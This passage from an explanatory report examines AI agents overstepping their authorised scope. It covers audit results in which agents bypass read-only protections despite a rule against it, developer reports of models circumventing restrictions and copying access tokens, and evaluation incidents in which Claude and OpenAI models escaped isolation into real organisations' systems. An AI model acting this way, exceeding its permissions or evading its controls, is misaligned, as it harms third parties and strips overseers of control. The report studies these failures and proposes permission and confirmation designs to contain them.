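| The user only asks questions about the code | Changing any file | 6 to 31% |
| A file the agent needs to change is read-only | Getting around the protection | 87 to 94% |

The high rate in the last row is weak evidence that the agents would ignore a prohibition. A read-only file may be protected on purpose or may have the wrong setting, and the models' comments often treated the error as something to fix. Lim and Neo therefore repeated those audits with a project rule that agents must not edit read-only files or change their permissions. The rate fell to zero for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 still got around the protection in 13 of 100 audits.

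This test distinguishes agents that don't know about a boundary from agents that know about it and cross it. Terra and DeepSeek apparently just didn't know that the protection was deliberate. In one audit, Kimi K3 called the rule a hard constraint in its written reasoning and then concluded that it needed to work around it. That is the clearest sign in any of these studies of an agent recognizing a boundary and crossing it anyway, although a model's written reasoning may not reveal what drives its actions. In another audit, Kimi K3 lifted the protection, reread the rule and then left the file alone.

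The same DeepSeek model played the simulated user and the judges, which may have affected the results for the DeepSeek agent. A human reviewer also disagreed with the judge in three of ten audits about questions. In all three, the agent had changed only comments or documentation, which the judge's instructions counted as overstepping but the reviewer did not. The researchers had to decide whether a changed comment matters, just as the greenhouse manager has to decide which variables are outside the task's boundary.

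### What developers report

Lim and Neo also collect statements from the companies that build such models. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3 can be too proactive and make unexpected decisions when the user's intention is unclear. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 has, in rare cases, tried to get around restrictions to reach some version of a user's goal. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol once copied access tokens to another machine to restart a stalled job, although the user had only asked it to keep the job alive. Anthropic and OpenAI found their cases by monitoring internal use, and outside researchers can't examine that data.

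In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model could continue a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that was unsafe. It was also less reliable than its predecessor at explaining what it had done, which makes overstepping harder for a user to notice.

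The same model had become less likely to stop before a task is complete, a failing OpenAI calls laziness. Jain described a difficult balance between keeping an agent inside its scope and letting it push through obstacles. One reason, as the read-only files suggest, may be that a safeguard and a fault can produce the same error message, so training that rewards getting past faults may also teach an agent to get past safeguards. OpenAI has said it will investigate the cause of the regression.

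### Evaluations that reached real organisations

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a security evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. The incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation (quoted in Willison, 2026).

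PBS reports that the Claude models were given a fictional scenario in which their task was to break into another machine on the network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the models' instructions also stated that they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was false because of a faulty set-up. An agent that believed these instructions would assume that any machine it could reach was part of the exercise. Its first step into a real system may therefore have come from a false model of the world, even if it meant to stay within the exercise.

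The models behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that the system was real, while an internal research model stopped when it recognised this. The third model, Claude Mythos 5, published a harmful software package that 15 real systems downloaded. Six of 141,006 runs reached a real organisation, or about one in 23,500. This rate isn't comparable with ScopeBench's violation rates because most runs may have had no route to a real organisation.

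OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company's models circumvented the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels and compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and an unreleased research model was the main cause. OpenAI describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. CyberScoop (2026) reports that the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, and that the company considers the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security.

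It is less clear what these agents considered part of the exercise. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the evaluation in Hugging Face's datasets and might not have regarded this as cheating. Fortune also notes that OpenAI had already said the agents acted only to solve the evaluation. This motive would explain why they went to Hugging Face, but it doesn't show that they believed they were allowed to.

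### Scopes in words and scopes in permissions

A written scope reduces overstepping but doesn't prevent it. According to *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), earlier research mostly tries to enforce a scope from outside the agent. Such enforcement can, for example, restrict the agent's tools or hold back a sensitive action until the user confirms it. The paper instead examines whether agents stay within what their users authorised when nothing enforces it.

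To enforce a scope stated in a sentence, someone has to translate that sentence into permissions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends a separate layer that specifies named resources, permitted operations, limits on time and value, and the actions that need approval. The table shows what that layer could specify for three requests from the greenhouse manager.

| Request | Possible permission | What the permission still allows |
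|---|---|---|
| "Tidy the records folder" | Delete files in that folder only | Deleting the only copy of the soil tests |
| "Order seeds for spring" | Spend up to 200 euros with one supplier | Buying the wrong seeds, with no refund |
| "Move my meeting with Ella" | Edit the shared calendar | Cancelling a colleague's meeting |

The calendar row adapts an example from *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), which argues that access to a shared calendar doesn't give an agent the authority to cancel other people's meetings. It recommends permissions that name the people affected as well as the resource. That would solve the calendar problem, but the folder is harder because a permission that protected the soil tests would have to specify which files are rubbish, and the manager asked the agent to tidy up because she didn't want to work that out herself.

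A language model could write the permissions, but then somebody has to check that they match what the user meant. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes three ways to do this. The system could show the user a readable summary to approve or narrow, which takes the user effort. Organisations could approve templates for common tasks in advance, which makes agents less flexible. Or researchers could develop a formal translation from ordinary language into permissions, with provable properties. None of these has guarantees yet, and the paper describes an unresolved tension between making a scope precise enough for a machine to enforce and making it plain enough for a non-expert to check.

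Permissions also fail if the agent can change them. In the continuation audits, the read-only setting was technically a permission, but the agents could often remove or bypass it, so it worked more like a written request. A limit enforced outside the agent's reach can still have gaps. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an OpenAI agent that was supposed to train offline but reached a public chatbot on 20 September through a hole in the network restrictions. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

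When neither the wording of the task nor the permissions settle a case, the remaining safeguard is to ask the user. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends grouping low-risk actions and pausing before the first change with serious consequences. The agent's question should show the exact effect and the alternatives, because a vague "continue?" doesn't tell the user what the agent is about to do. In the tidy-up, the agent should name the backup and say that no other copy exists, which it can do only if it has checked.

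Caldwell and colleagues also intend ScopeBench to measure such controls, by keeping the model fixed and adding, for example, a check on each command or a human checkpoint. Their pilot varied only the model, within a single framework, so it doesn't show how many of the 558 crossings a given control would have stopped or how much permitted work it would have blocked.
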